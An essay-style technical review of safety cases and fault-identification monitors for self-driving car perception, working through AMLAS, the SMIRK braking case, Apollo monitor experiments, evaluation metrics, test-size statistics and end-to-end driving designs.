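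Fault identification belongs mainly in the last stage. Developers keep an "erroneous behaviour log" of the wrong inputs and outputs they expect. They have to argue that the system will detect any of these errors that could violate a safety requirement, and that it will respond acceptably. For example, they may expect the detector to lose a pedestrian for a few frames when something blocks the view. The system can treat the pedestrian as still present during those frames, because people don't suddenly cease to exist.

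The AMLAS guidance does not require the system to identify a faulty module, but a suitable response depends on the kind of error. In another of its examples, the developers assume that a pedestrian detector will work only in daylight, so the car measures the light and hands control to the driver when it gets too dark. The imaginary robotaxi has no driver, so it would need a different response.

AMLAS also takes the system's safety requirements as given and leaves them to be justified in the vehicle's wider safety case. A developer could follow all six stages and prove that a detector meets a 7 per cent limit on misses without showing that 7 per cent is safe. The calculation by Salay and colleagues addresses this gap.

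Shahbeigi and colleagues built on the second stage of AMLAS to tie pedestrian-detection requirements to specific kinds of camera degradation. *Assuring the Safety of Reinforcement Learning Components* (2025) adapts AMLAS to software that learns by trial and error, using a simple vehicle that must reach a goal without hitting an obstacle or staying long in unsafe zones. *A Scalable Framework for Safety Assurance of Self-Driving Vehicles* (2025) fairly criticises AMLAS for concentrating on development instead of operation and for relying on manual work with little software support. Its objection that case studies are lacking is less convincing, because a detailed one had appeared three years earlier.

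### SMIRK: a complete published case

*Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (Borg, Henriksson et al., 2022) applies AMLAS to SMIRK, a pedestrian emergency-braking system that runs in a simulator. When the radar detects an object that the car would reach within four seconds, a neural network checks the camera image for a pedestrian. If it finds one, a monitor checks whether that part of the image resembles the training data, and the car brakes only if it does.

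The monitor is an autoencoder, a network that compresses an image and then tries to reconstruct it. It reconstructs familiar images well and unfamiliar ones badly, so a large difference between the original and the reconstruction suggests an input unlike the training data. Borg and colleagues added the monitor to keep the car from braking for objects such as cones and pyramids.

Engineers who had not helped to develop the network then tested it on about 209,000 new images.

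| Measure | Limit | Network alone | Network with monitor |
|---|---|---|---|
| False detections per image, within 80 metres | 0.1% | 0.21% | 0.015% |
| Images with a missed pedestrian, within 50 metres | 7% | 0.18% | 3.2% |
| Five-image sequences with two or more misses, within 80 metres | 1% in the requirement, 3% in the results | 0.13% | 2.3% |

The monitor solved the problem of false detections, which would otherwise have made SMIRK fail its requirements. But it raised the number of images with a missed pedestrian within 50 metres from 165 to 2,927. With the monitor, SMIRK does not meet the written requirement that 99 per cent of sequences have no more than one miss. Borg and colleagues concluded that SMIRK met every requirement, but for sequences that is true only of the 3 per cent limit in their results.

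Across all distances, the monitor added 2,762 misses, and 2,546 of them were of one simulated person, a construction worker who was the only adult man in the verification images. The network alone had missed him in 54 of about 67,600 images. The monitor rejected the network's correct detections of him, probably because his work clothes were unfamiliar. Borg and colleagues had trained both the network and the monitor on people in casual and business clothes. SMIRK never re-evaluates an object after the monitor rejects it, so one wrong diagnosis can last for the rest of an encounter.

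The monitor can't catch a pedestrian whom the network misses, because it examines an image only after the network has reported someone. It therefore supports a claim about needless braking but not the monitor claim in the night case. Borg and colleagues chose this design because SMIRK assists a human driver, who can brake for a missed pedestrian but can do little about sudden, needless braking. A driverless car has no driver to brake when the network misses someone.

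They also tested the whole system in 25 scenarios with a pedestrian, chosen from 2,430 combinations so that every pair of conditions appeared at least once. SMIRK braked in all 25 and avoided a collision in 23. In one collision, the pedestrian started 20 metres away and ran towards a car travelling at 16 metres per second, which hit them at almost full speed. In the other, the pedestrian started 15 metres away, and braking cut the car's speed from 11 to about 3 metres per second.

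Four of the scenarios included the construction worker, and SMIRK braked for him every time. These results alone would have given a reviewer no reason to suspect the monitor. The safety case covers only a simulated country road in clear daylight, with at most one pedestrian and no other traffic, so it provides no evidence about driving at night. It is valuable as a complete example that others can examine, and researchers still cite it, for instance in *Safety Case Patterns for VLA-based driving systems* (2026).

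### Measuring whether a claim is still true

A developer writes most of a safety case before the cars are in regular use, so some of its claims may be false or become false later. UL 4600 therefore requires safety performance indicators. Ratiu, Rohlinger and colleagues (2024), in *Towards an Argument Pattern for the Use of Safety Performance Indicators*, explain that each indicator belongs to a particular claim and compares a measurement with a threshold. If the measurement crosses the threshold, the claim is false. A claim can also be false without any indicator showing it.

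Lagging indicators count harm that has already happened, such as collisions, while leading indicators count earlier signs of trouble, such as unexpected activations of a safety function. UL 4600 does not accept lagging indicators alone, because a company would then learn that its safety case was wrong only after people were hurt.

A count of module faults could be a leading indicator. Suppose the night case relies on the camera module missing at most 1 pedestrian in 100. Staff review recordings of 20,000 night encounters and find 260 camera misses, or 1.3 per cent, so the claim is false. If software attributes the errors instead and wrongly assigns 80 of them to the lidar, the camera's count falls to 180, or 0.9 per cent, and the claim appears to hold. An indicator for a module can therefore be no more reliable than the method that attributes the errors. The developer should also count the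 pedestrians missing from the final list, because that count doesn't depend on attribution.

Both counts require knowing who was really there. *Coordinating Stakeholders in the Consideration of Performance Indicators and Respective Interface Requirements* (Schubert, Loba et al., 2026) uses the example of a pedestrian on a crossing and points out that a car cannot directly measure its own probability of missing that person. It suggests substitutes, such as disagreement between several versions of a network, or the weather, time of day and speed. These can show that misses have become more likely, but several networks trained on similar images may all wrongly agree that a dark street is empty.

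Ratiu and colleagues want engineers to find the root cause of every violation so that they can choose the right response, which may be a software update, a lower speed, a smaller operating area or, in an extreme case, taking the whole fleet off the road. They also propose indicators that test the other indicators. One records violations for which nobody could find a conclusive cause, which they say calls for better diagnostics in the car. Another records violations that continue after a supposed remedy, as would happen if engineers had repaired the wrong module. These proposals let a developer measure and improve fault identification, although Ratiu and colleagues had not yet tried them on a real fleet.

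Researchers have also tried to update a safety case automatically. *Reconciling Safety Measurement and Dynamic Assurance* (2024) describes software that links indicators to the claims, assumptions and evidence they affect. Herd, Heinemann and colleagues (2026), in *A Subjective Logic-based method for runtime confidence updates in safety arguments*, go further and recalculate confidence in a claim as the car drives. They divide confidence into belief, disbelief and uncertainty, which add up to 1. For *r* good frames and *s* bad ones, these are

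$$\text{belief} = \frac{r}{r+s+2}, \quad \text{disbelief} = \frac{s}{r+s+2}, \quad \text{uncertainty} = \frac{2}{r+s+2}$$

A test of the method used a simulated detector of traffic cones. A frame is bad if the detector misses at least half of the cones within a set distance, and the software considers ten frames at a time. Ten good frames give a belief of 0.83 and an uncertainty of 0.17. If three of the ten are bad, belief falls to 0.58 and disbelief rises to 0.25. The software combines each result with its existing confidence in the claim and then applies an extra penalty for bad frames, so confidence falls quickly and recovers slowly. This suits a safety claim because a few failures can matter more than a long run of successes.

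However, their software counts a frame without any cones as good, so confidence in the detector would rise on an empty road. This is a minor flaw in their simulator, because it supplies the true position of every cone. On a real street at night, a car that misses a pedestrian may record the street as empty. If its developer used the same rule, each such miss would increase confidence in the detector. A better rule would count only frames in which another source has confirmed that someone is there.

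### How a safety case can mislead

A company may decide when to launch and then write a safety case to justify the date. Its engineers would tend to look for evidence that supports the decision and stop when they had enough. *Assurance 2.0* (2020) proposes countering this confirmation bias by having engineers search for defeaters and record how they dealt with each. This helps, but people whose bonuses depend on the launch may not search very hard. A stronger protection is to fix the thresholds for the indicators in advance and give them to a regulator, so that the company can't relax them unnoticed after seeing the results. The SMIRK case's two different limits for missed sequences may be a slip, but reviewers should look for such differences.

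Reviewers can do so only if they have the data. Borg and colleagues published SMIRK's code, requirements, detailed results and 185 gigabytes of images, so an outsider can discover that the monitor mostly rejected one man. Few companies would publish as much about a commercial car. Even for a simulated demonstration, Borg and colleagues found their industrial partners "highly reluctant" to attach their names to anything that might suggest liability.

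Lee and colleagues suggest that government bodies or accredited third parties check the evidence behind safety cases for AI systems, and that a registry keep the approved versions. These reviewers could see confidential data that the public cannot. For the night case, they should at least receive each module's miss rates in different conditions and the number of times the monitor identified the wrong module as faulty, because with only an overall pass rate they would have to take the company's word for the rest.

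A developer may also wrongly assume that a monitor is independent of the detector. The night case treats the monitor as a second chance to detect a pedestrian, which is worth much less if both networks were trained on the same images. SMIRK's monitor and detector were, so an unnoticed weakness in those images, such as a lack of pedestrians in work clothes, could affect both.

The developer can answer this criticism by stating independence as a claim and supporting it with its own evidence, instead of assuming it. The most direct evidence is a count of the pedestrians that both the detector and the monitor missed. A monitor that uses simple rules and a different sensor should share fewer weaknesses with the detector. Buerkle and colleagues' lidar grid is a good example when the main detector uses a camera, but it would share some weaknesses with a lidar detector.

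## What evidence would show that fault identification works

A safety case that relies on fault identification needs evidence that the monitor correctly identifies the unreliable module early enough to help, in the conditions where the car drives. Researchers have tested such monitors mostly in simulators and on recordings. Some results are encouraging, but the headline figures can make a monitor look much better than it would be in traffic.

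### The Apollo experiment of 2022

Antonante and colleagues tested their methods on version 7 of Baidu's Apollo in a driving simulator. They wrote ten difficult scenarios, including an overturned truck, two turkeys in the road and a pedestrian who steps out from behind a parked truck, and varied the time of day and the weather. Every 0.3 seconds, the monitor ran its 18 tests and estimated which of the 16 failure modes were active. This produced 1,650 samples. They used 1,320 for training, 165 for validation and 165 for the final test. At that rate, the full set covers just over eight minutes of driving, and the test samples cover about 50 seconds.

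The table gives the percentage of failure modes that each method judged correctly.

| Method | All | Outputs | Modules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most probable explanation (factor graph) | 93.30% | 96.72% | 83.03% |
| Best graph neural network | 92.84% | 96.46% | 81.97% |
| Smallest explanation | 91.06% | 93.69% | 83.18% |
| Reliability ranking | 92.39% | 94.65% | 85.61% |
| Blame everything in a failed test's scope | 84.85% | 89.09% | 72.12% |

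Antonante and colleagues call 96.72 per cent the overall accuracy in their discussion, but their table gives that figure for outputs alone. The table must be right, because averaging twelve output failure modes at 96.72 per cent with four module failure modes at 83.03 per cent gives an overall accuracy of 93.30 per cent.

The reliability ranking is a very simple rule that marks the lower-ranked module as faulty whenever two outputs disagree. The designers ranked the radar as most reliable, followed by fusion, lidar and camera. The rule can never mark the radar as faulty, yet it identified faulty modules slightly better than the factor graph did, with 565 correct answers out of 660 against 548. When the monitor also compared successive moments, the factor graph was slightly ahead, so neither method is clearly better.

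The module scores are a more serious problem because Antonante and colleagues counted a module as faulty whenever its output contained an error. A monitor that correctly reported that fusion had only passed on an error would have been marked wrong. The reliability ranking had an advantage because it used the same rule to produce its answers. The factor graph made only 65 mistakes about outputs, so applying the rule to its output answers would have left at most 65 of its 660 module answers wrong. Its module accuracy would have risen from 83 to at least 90 per cent without any better diagnosis. The experiment is therefore reasonable evidence of how well the monitors identify faulty outputs, but weak evidence of how well they find where errors begin.

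The output labels are also flawed. Antonante and colleagues produced them by using the same three tests to compare each obstacle list with the simulator's true list, so a missed pedestrian and a ghost obstacle can cancel out in the labels, just as they can in the misdetection test.

They also simulated the deer crossing described earlier, which they had kept out of the training data. The first alarm came 7.19 seconds before the car hit the deer. The car was travelling at 8.43 metres per second and could brake at 6 metres per second squared, so it needed 1.4 seconds to stop. In ten further runs with different light and weather, the average warning was 7.54 seconds and the monitor raised no false alarms. A car that braked at the first alarm and kept braking would have had ample time to stop. However, the alarm stopped for a few metres while the deer was still ahead, and a car that sped up again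 would have lost some of the benefit. The simulated car did not respond to the alarms, so the experiment did not test whether they would prevent a collision.

### Why accuracy is a poor headline figure

Most failure modes are inactive most of the time, so a monitor can achieve high accuracy without ever reporting a fault. The accuracy, precision and recall that Antonante and colleagues published for the factor graph are consistent with a test set of 1,980 labels, of which 146 were active output failures. On such a test set, a monitor that never reported a fault would be right about the other 1,834 labels, an accuracy of 92.6 per cent.

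The factor graph's accuracy of 96.72 per cent looks less impressive beside that figure, and it does not show how many failures the graph missed. The graph found 98 of the 146 failures, missed the other 48 and reported 17 that did not exist. Its recall, the share of real failures it found, was 67 per cent, and its precision, the share of its reports that were correct, was 85 per cent.

The same problem affects the module scores. At most 146 of the 660 module labels could have been active, so a monitor that never reported a fault would have scored at least 77.9 per cent. One of the neural networks scored lower, at 68.64 per cent.

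Antonante and colleagues also measured fault detection. The factor graph was right about modules in 65 per cent of samples, against 89 per cent for the rule that labels everything faulty after a failed test. The factor graph did worse because it sometimes treats a failed test as a false alarm. They sensibly concluded that a simple method is enough for detection and the factor graph is better suited to identification.

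The problem with accuracy is even clearer with a newer monitor. In *TRIM*, Yatbaz, Koufos and Dianati (2026) describe software that tracks the internal activity of a lidar detector over a few frames and estimates whether the detector has just missed a road user ahead. They tested it on 6,019 frames from nuScenes, a public collection of real-road recordings. The detector missed at least one road user in 918 of these frames.

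| Monitor | Frames with a miss that it caught | Good frames with a false alarm | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always silent | 0% | 0% | 84.7% |
| TRIM, less sensitive setting | 50% | 23.9% | 72.1% |
| TRIM, more sensitive setting | 95% | 75.9% | 34.9% |

The useless monitor has the highest accuracy of the three. At the more sensitive setting, TRIM would raise more than one false alarm per second even at two frames per second, so a car could not brake for every alarm. Using several frames did help, since an equivalent monitor that used one frame at a time had a false-alarm rate of 81.8 per cent. Yatbaz and colleagues present TRIM as an additional signal, not a standalone safety mechanism. TRIM does not identify which object the detector missed or why.

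Using the detector's own confidence to warn of missed objects worked worse than guessing. Frames with a missed object tend to contain more objects, and the detector is likely to be very sure of at least one of them.

### Missed faults, false alarms and warning time

A developer should report at least four measures instead of a single accuracy:

- The missed-fault rate is the number of faults the monitor did not report, divided by the number that occurred.
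- The false-alarm rate is the number of fault-free samples in which the monitor raised an alarm, divided by all fault-free samples.
- The wrong-module rate is the share of detected faults that the monitor attributed to the wrong module.
- The warning time is the time between the alarm and the last moment at which the car could still prevent a collision.

A low false-alarm rate can still mean frequent alarms. A monitor that checks perception every 0.3 seconds makes 12,000 checks an hour, so a false-alarm rate of 0.1 per cent would produce 12 false alarms an hour. Developers should therefore also state the number of false alarms per hour of driving.

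Researchers usually measure warning time up to the collision, which overstates the time available. In the deer scenario, the car would have travelled about 6 metres while braking to a stop, so it had to start braking at least 0.7 seconds before impact. If it also needed half a second to respond, about 6 of the 7.19 seconds of warning were usable. An average warning time can also hide short warnings, so developers should report how often the warning came too late.

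### Weighing a fault by its effect on the planned path

Failing to detect a vehicle parked in a side street is a fault, but it may make no difference to the drive. Kaul, Bultmann and colleagues (2026), in *Effort-Based Criticality Metrics for Evaluating 3D Perception Errors in Autonomous Driving*, therefore calculated how hard a car would have to brake or steer because of each error. In recordings from two public datasets, between 65 and 93 per cent of the errors fell below their chosen thresholds for a critical error. In one recording, a detector failed for about 16 seconds to report a vehicle directly ahead, which would have required braking at up to 2.4 metres per second squared. In another, a detector reported an object that did not exist for 19 seconds. They calculated that braking for it would have reduced the car's speed by a total of 7.2 metres per second, when the car was travelling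 at only about 8.

How long a fault lasts also matters. In the simulations reported in *Injecting Hallucinations in Autonomous Vehicles* (2025), missed detections and blind regions were the faults most strongly associated with accidents. Fault rates of 1 and 5 per cent made no statistically significant difference to the odds of an accident. The study therefore recommends monitoring how often faults occur and how long they last.

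A car can also estimate the importance of a fault while driving. Antonante, Veer and colleagues (2023), in *Task-Aware Risk Estimation of Perception Failures for Autonomous Vehicles*, proposed a method with four steps:

1. A monitor identifies the fault, such as a vehicle that the camera module missed and the radar module detected.
2. Software constructs plausible alternative scenes, here with a vehicle where the radar reports one.
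3. A prediction program samples 1,000 possible futures for the scene the car perceives and 1,000 for the alternatives. It assumes that the car follows its current plan and gives each future a risk score, based for example on how close another vehicle comes and how fast it approaches.
4. The monitor raises an alarm if the alternatives are much riskier than the perceived scene.

They call the quantity in the last step relative scenario risk:

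$$R = P(B > \theta \mid A \le \theta)$$

Here *A* is the risk score in the perceived scene, *B* is the score in the alternative scenes, and *θ* is a limit. In the most successful version, *θ* is high enough that 99 per cent of the futures in the perceived scene score within it. The monitor raises an alarm when *R* exceeds 0.9 with 90 per cent confidence. If the missed vehicle is waiting far behind the car, adding it hardly changes the scores and *R* stays low. If the vehicle is about to cross the car's path, most of the alternative futures score above the limit and *R* is close to 1.

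One test of fault identification used 100 simulated scenarios with deliberate perception errors, 24 of which ended in a collision. The new method raised an alarm in 22 of those 24 and in 5 of the other 76. A more cautious method, which assumed that other road users might steer into the car, raised an alarm in 23 of the collision scenarios but also in about 71 of the harmless ones. The new method warned of collisions an average of 4.72 seconds ahead, but half the warnings came no more than about 3 seconds ahead.

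This is good evidence that a correct diagnosis would be useful, but not that a monitor can make one. Antonante and colleagues built the alternative scenes in these tests by adding small random errors to the simulator's true object positions, without running a fault monitor. A real monitor might wrongly identify the radar as faulty when the camera and lidar modules had both missed a man in dark clothes. The alternative scene would then be an empty road, and the calculated risk would be low.

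Correcting a perception error can make the driving worse. *The Decision Value of Perception Compute* (Cong and Luong, 2026) compared the same detectors at low and high image resolution. When switching to high resolution changed the quality of the driving decision, it made the decision worse in 34 to 62 per cent of cases, depending on the dataset and the planning software. In one frame, the higher resolution revealed a bus that the detector had missed at low resolution, but the software wrongly placed the bus in the car's path and braked hard. A test of fault identification should therefore also compare how the car drives with and without the monitor.

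### From simulated drives to a real car

In *Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety*, Miao, Darir and Mitra (2026) made such a comparison for a camera-based system that keeps a car in its lane and at a safe distance behind another vehicle. They collected about 5,000 pairs of perception reports and true states in a simulator and used them to train a network that converts each report into a range of states the car might be in. The car then acts on the riskiest state in the range, such as the shortest plausible distance to the vehicle ahead.

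The tests covered 54 combinations of three roads, six weather conditions and three steering controllers. With perception alone, 45 were unsafe, including every run in fog and rain. The correction made 33 of the 45 safe, and those drives took on average 2.8 per cent longer than with perfect perception. In the other 12, the true state was sometimes outside the predicted range. On separate test data, the range contained the true state 91.2 per cent of the time.

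How often the correction worked depended heavily on the car's controller. It made all 15 unsafe drives safe with one controller, 12 of 15 with another, and only 6 of 15 with the third. A developer who changed the controller could not assume that the overall success rate of 73 per cent still applied.

This method does not identify a faulty module. A car may not need a diagnosis while driving if a cautious assumption delays it by only a few seconds. Such a short delay is more plausible when the car is following one other vehicle in a lane than in a busy city, where a car that always assumed the worst might hardly move.

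Aslam, Habib and colleagues (2026), in *Connected Dependability Cage*, tested two monitors in a real Volkswagen ID.3, though in a car park. One monitor compares the objects that a camera model and a lidar model report in a zone around the car. The zone's size depends on the car's speed and steering. The team put a box with a poster of a car on it in the vehicle's path. The camera model classified it as a truck, while the lidar model recognised no vehicle. The monitor detected the disagreement and triggered an emergency stop.

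The design uses a majority vote to exclude a faulty model, but the test had only two models. There is no majority when two models disagree, so the test showed that the system could detect a fault, but not that it could identify the faulty model. Stopping was still reasonable because there was a real box, although there was no truck.

The second monitor looks for scenes unlike the training data. When an actor lay on the ground in front of the car, the monitor triggered an emergency stop. Aslam and colleagues then retrained the perception model on recordings of this encounter. Afterwards the model recognised the person and the monitor no longer raised an alarm, so the car depended on its ordinary planning software to stop. The result shows how a monitor can help engineers find missing training data, but not that the model would recognise a different person in another position.

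The tests covered each monitor separately and did not include the planned switch to a simpler backup perception system. Error rates were not reported, and quantitative tests on public roads were left to future work.

### How many trials are enough

A developer who reports a low error rate should also state how high the true rate could be. Antonante and colleagues give a formula for this in their 2022 paper. With confidence 1 − *δ*, the expected number of mistakes per sample is at most the average in the test plus

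$$N\sqrt{\frac{\ln(2/\delta)}{2n}}$$

where *N* is the number of failure modes and *n* is the number of independent samples. With 16 failure modes, 165 samples and 95 per cent confidence, this is

$$16\sqrt{\frac{\ln 40}{330}} \approx 1.7$$

The factor graph averaged about 1.1 mistakes per sample in the test. The guarantee adds 1.7 to that average, giving a limit of 2.8. To reduce the added amount to 0.1, the developer would need about 47,000 independent samples. Antonante and colleagues write that most of their methods should make less than one mistake with high probability. But at 95 per cent confidence, the 165 test samples support limits for the factor graph of about 1.7 mistakes for outputs and 1.1 for modules.

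A simpler rule applies when a test records no failures at all. If the true failure probability is *p*, the chance of no failures in *n* independent trials is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 0.05 and solving for *p* gives the 95 per cent upper limit, which is approximately 3/*n*. The ten deer runs without a false alarm are therefore compatible with a false alarm in as many as 26 per cent of runs. (The approximation gives 30 per cent, because it is less exact for small numbers.)

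The imaginary robotaxi from the previous section shows how many tests a company might need.

| Claim | Independent trials needed if none fails |
|---|---|
| The monitor detects at least 90 per cent of missed pedestrians | 29 missed pedestrians |
| The monitor identifies the wrong module less than 4.5 per cent of the time | 66 faults |
| Perception misses at most 1 pedestrian in 1,000 | About 3,000 pedestrians |

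One failure raises the first figure from 29 to 46 and the second from 66 to 104. If perception misses only 1 pedestrian in 1,000, the car would have to meet about 29,000 pedestrians to produce even 29 misses, so developers have to create most of the faults for such a test.

These calculations assume that trials are independent, but consecutive video frames are not independent. Suppose a company records 60 pedestrians for five seconds each at ten frames per second, and the detector finds all of them in every frame. Treating the 3,000 frames as independent gives an upper limit of 0.1 per cent for the miss rate. But if the detector finds a pedestrian in one frame, it will probably find the same pedestrian in the next. The company has tested only 60 pedestrians, so the limit is about 5 per cent.

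Cong and Luong avoid this mistake by calculating uncertainty from whole scenes, sequences or recordings, never from single frames. They also keep each recording entirely in either the training data or the test data. Antonante and colleagues say they divided their 1,650 samples by percentage, but do not mention keeping neighbouring moments together. If two samples taken 0.3 seconds apart from the same crossing were split between the training and test data, the test was easier than one on a new scenario would be.

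Failure rates also vary with conditions, and an average can hide this. *CUBICS* (Herd, Kelly and Trapp, 2026) calculates a camera detector's performance separately for each combination of weather and time of day.

| Conditions | People in the images | People detected |
|---|---|---|
| All | 24,650 | 65% |
| Clear, daytime | 4,242 | 65% |
| Rain, night | 375 | 58% |
| Fog, dawn or dusk | 22 | 23% |

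The overall figure is precise but would badly mislead anyone who planned to operate in fog at dawn. Only 22 people appeared in the images taken in those conditions, so the true detection rate there could be between about 8 and 45 per cent. Herd and colleagues treat this mainly as a condition that needs more tests, but even 45 per cent is far below the average, so a company already has enough evidence to keep its cars out of such fog until it has improved the detector. Herd and colleagues' method also depends on recording the conditions correctly. When they deliberately counted some clear-weather results as fog, the detector seemed to perform better in fog than it did.

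Software updates also break the assumption that trials are independent and have a fixed failure rate. Suppose a company has tested five versions of its detector on 600 pedestrians each, without a miss. It cannot count these as 3,000 tests of the latest version, because that version may have a weakness that the earlier ones lacked. The 600 tests of the latest version support an upper limit of 0.5 per cent on its miss rate, rather than the 0.1 per cent that 3,000 tests would support. Earlier results can still help if the company shows that the updates did not affect the relevant part of the system, but this is difficult to show for a retrained network.

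### Evidence a sceptical assessor could accept

An assessor who doubts a company's monitor could reasonably ask for six kinds of evidence. None of the rules and standards described earlier requires all six. The last column of the table contains proposals based on the strengths and weaknesses of the experiments above.

| Evidence | What rules, standards or guidance already cover | Proposed addition |
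|---|---|---|
| Injected faults | ISO 26262 sets numerical targets for random hardware failures | Perception errors that begin in a known module |
| Common-cause tests | ISO 26262 requires sufficient independence before a developer lowers the level of a requirement shared between redundant elements | Fog, glare and other conditions that affect several modules at once |
| Held-out conditions | The AMLAS guidance asks for verification data that had no part in development | Whole places and weather conditions that the developers have not used |
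| Replay of real incidents | No general duty, but NHTSA has asked Tesla whether one technique would have helped in each crash | Regular replay of crashes and near misses through the monitor |
| Independent labelling | No explicit requirement | Labels for causes as well as outputs, from people who have not seen the monitor's answers |
| Repetition after updates | ISO/PAS 8800 covers revalidating and reapproving a retrained network | New identification tests whenever a detector, the fusion software or the monitor changes |

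Engineers should inject each fault where it would begin in practice. To test whether a monitor can identify a camera fault, they could add glare to the camera image and let the error pass through fusion. They would know that the camera module was the source, so they could check that the monitor did not attribute the error to fusion. Deleting a pedestrian from the fused list would not test this, because the camera module's output would be unaffected.

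Tests should also vary the size of the fault. In 2021, Buerkle and colleagues added position and speed errors of known size to a simulator's correct object list. With grid cells 0.5 metres wide, their monitor detected more than 90 per cent of constant position errors once these reached 0.7 metres. With 0.2-metre cells, it reached the same detection rate at 0.4 metres. It reliably detected brief speed errors above 2 metres per second, but constant ones only above 6, twice the size they considered critical. An assessor can use such results to see which dangerous errors the monitor will miss. When Buerkle and colleagues repeated the position test with real lidar recordings, the monitor never detected more than about 90 per cent of the errors, because other objects partly or fully blocked some of the displaced ones from the lidar.

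To test whether a monitor can identify faults with a common cause, engineers could apply the same simulated fog to the camera and lidar data and place a pedestrian where only the radar detects her. The correct diagnosis is that the camera and lidar modules are both wrong. A monitor that identifies the radar as faulty fails the test, even if it performs perfectly when only one module is faulty. The company should report these results separately, because combining them with results from many easy single faults could hide poor performance on common-cause faults.

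Held-out conditions test whether the monitor works beyond the examples its developers knew about. An assessor could choose a town, a season or a type of clothing absent from the training data. In the SMIRK case, one simulated construction worker revealed a weakness that thousands of images of people in other clothes had not. The assessor should choose the condition after the developers have finished adjusting the monitor, so that they cannot prepare for it.

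Real incidents include combinations of events that nobody thought to simulate. A company could replay the sensor data from a crash like the one in San Francisco and check whether its monitor identifies the inaccurate track of the woman in front of the car. There are too few such incidents to establish an error rate, and developers may adjust the monitor until it passes the famous ones. A replay also cannot show what would have happened if the car had braked earlier, because the recording contains only what the sensors measured on the original path. Engineers would have to reconstruct the scene in a simulator to test that.

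The people who label the test data should use information the monitor does not have, such as an additional sensor or a later view of an object that was partly hidden. They should label who was on the road separately from where the error began. Deciding where the error began often requires judgement, so two people should do it independently and the company should report how often they disagreed. If experts cannot agree whether the detector or fusion was at fault, the company should not count either answer as a clear success for the monitor.

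A company can automatically repeat the injected faults and the replays after an update. But if engineers see the results each time and adjust the software to improve them, the tests gradually become part of the development data. An assessor could prevent this by keeping some tests secret and replacing any that the company has seen.

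## Assurance when the driving system has no separate modules

A test that compares the obstacles detected by camera and lidar needs a separate list from each sensor. In end-to-end driving, one learned network takes in sensor data and produces the path the car will follow, and it may never produce a list of obstacles. Developers train the whole network at once, using software that adjusts its internal numbers to reduce the difference between its path and the one a human driver took.

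"You can still have modules and train things end-to-end," Waymo's Dragomir Anguelov says in Understanding AI's *Waymo and Tesla’s self-driving systems are more similar than people think*. Hybrid designs do this and keep some outputs that people can read, such as detected objects.

### Which designs the companies describe

Wayve, a British company that supplies driving software to carmakers, describes something close to a single network. In Sequoia Capital's *How End-to-End Learning Created Autonomous Driving 2.0*, Wayve's chief executive, Alex Kendall, agreed with an interviewer who summarized the system as sensor inputs, motion output and a gigantic neural network in the middle. Tesla's head of AI, Ashok Elluswamy, also describes one continuously trained network, according to Teslarati's *Tesla VP explains why end-to-end AI is the future of self-driving*. He has said that Tesla used to prefer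 modules because they were "so much easier to debug", but found human values hard to write as code.

Waymo describes a hybrid design in *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025). One part fuses camera, lidar and radar data, a second interprets unusual scenes, and a third uses their results to produce a path. The parts exchange embeddings, which are lists of numbers whose meaning the network learns in training, but the system also produces explicit objects. Separate software in the car then checks each proposed path.

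Mobileye, which supplies driving systems to carmakers, uses separate components for sensing, planning and acting, each with its own models, according to its *Compound AI* (2025). The chip company NVIDIA runs an end-to-end system in parallel with a conventional safety system. Tech Defused reports that the safety system is fully traceable and that an evaluator decides which of the two is active.

### What happens to the question of which module failed

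Suppose a car with a single network drives towards the woman in low sun and outputs only a path. If engineers give the network and the path one failure mode each, the diagnostic graph has two nodes. Identifying even one fault requires at least three nodes under the conditions described earlier, so the engineers can conclude only that the network failed, which they already knew.

A hybrid system gives assessors more to examine, but the planner may not have used the object list. A diagram in *ML at Waymo* (Tsui, 2026) shows the fusion part producing both objects and sensor embeddings, so an error could be in only one of them.

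| Object list | Planned path | Possible explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Includes the woman | Towards her | The embeddings lost her, or the planner had the information and chose badly |
| Omits her | Towards her | Fusion missed her, or the list and the planner went wrong separately |
| Omits her | Around her | The embeddings held information that the list lacked |

In the Tempe crash, investigators could trace how the system's changing classification of the woman affected its path prediction, because the prediction software used that classification. In a hybrid, engineers have to establish such a connection by experiment, for example by altering the embeddings and checking whether the path changes.

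### Extra object outputs

Developers often train a driving network to detect objects as well as to drive. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua (2026), in *Driving The Long Tail*, explain that this helps because a recorded drive shows only one of many acceptable paths, and a rare but important detail may not have affected that path. A network can also learn a shortcut, such as stopping when the surrounding cars stop, without using the traffic light.

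An object list could expose that shortcut, since a car that stops at a red light without listing the light may be following the other cars. If engineers know what was in the scene, they can also measure how often the list is wrong. But a pedestrian missing from the list shows only that the part producing the list made an error, and a complete list does not prove that the planner used it.

*Hint-AD* (Ding, Chen and colleagues, 2025) ties a system's written explanations to its intermediate outputs, so that they describe what the system detected and not just what a reader would find plausible. This makes the explanations easier to check, but engineers still have to show that the detected objects affected the path.

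### A second channel as a check

Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) describes a path checker that applies physical limits and traffic laws. A checker with its own perception could also catch a path that runs into someone the main network missed. Buerkle and colleagues' lidar grid could do this for a camera-only network. A conflict between the grid and the planned path would justify braking, but it would not show whether the network had missed the person or had detected them and planned badly.

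A second channel helps less if both channels fail in the same scenes. *AgentMoT* (2026) describes a driving system with three pathways for generating actions. At least one pathway had a recorded failure on 61 of 139 simulated training routes, and all three did on 32. If the pathways had failed independently, with at least one failing on 61 routes, all three would have failed on fewer than one route on average. The counts combine repeated runs, so the pathways did not necessarily fail at the same moment, but they suggest that routes that were hard for one pathway were often hard for the others.

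According to Driving Vision News's summary of a 2025 talk, Mobileye's design uses a primary system, a guardian and a fallback, so that at least two subsystems must be wrong before the whole system fails. The *AgentMoT* figures are a reason to measure how often two or more subsystems are wrong together. Kendall objects to hybrids of rules and learning because they can combine the disadvantages of both or simply add cost.

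### Scores for risk and unfamiliar inputs

A monitor can score each scene by how uncertain the network is or how little the scene resembles the network's training data. A high score may justify slowing down, but it is weak evidence of what caused a failure, because a network can handle an unfamiliar scene correctly and fail in a familiar one. In the SMIRK case, the system rejected correct detections of a construction worker because the monitor gave them high scores.

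Attribution, which estimates how much each part of an image influenced the output, gives a better clue. *Can Attribution Predict Planning Errors?* (2026) applies it to three end-to-end planners on the nuScenes recordings and reports that it can help predict planning risk. If the part of the image containing the woman had almost no influence on the path, engineers would have reason to think the network had not responded to her. They would still need to find out whether glare had erased her outline or the network had failed to respond to her even though she was visible.

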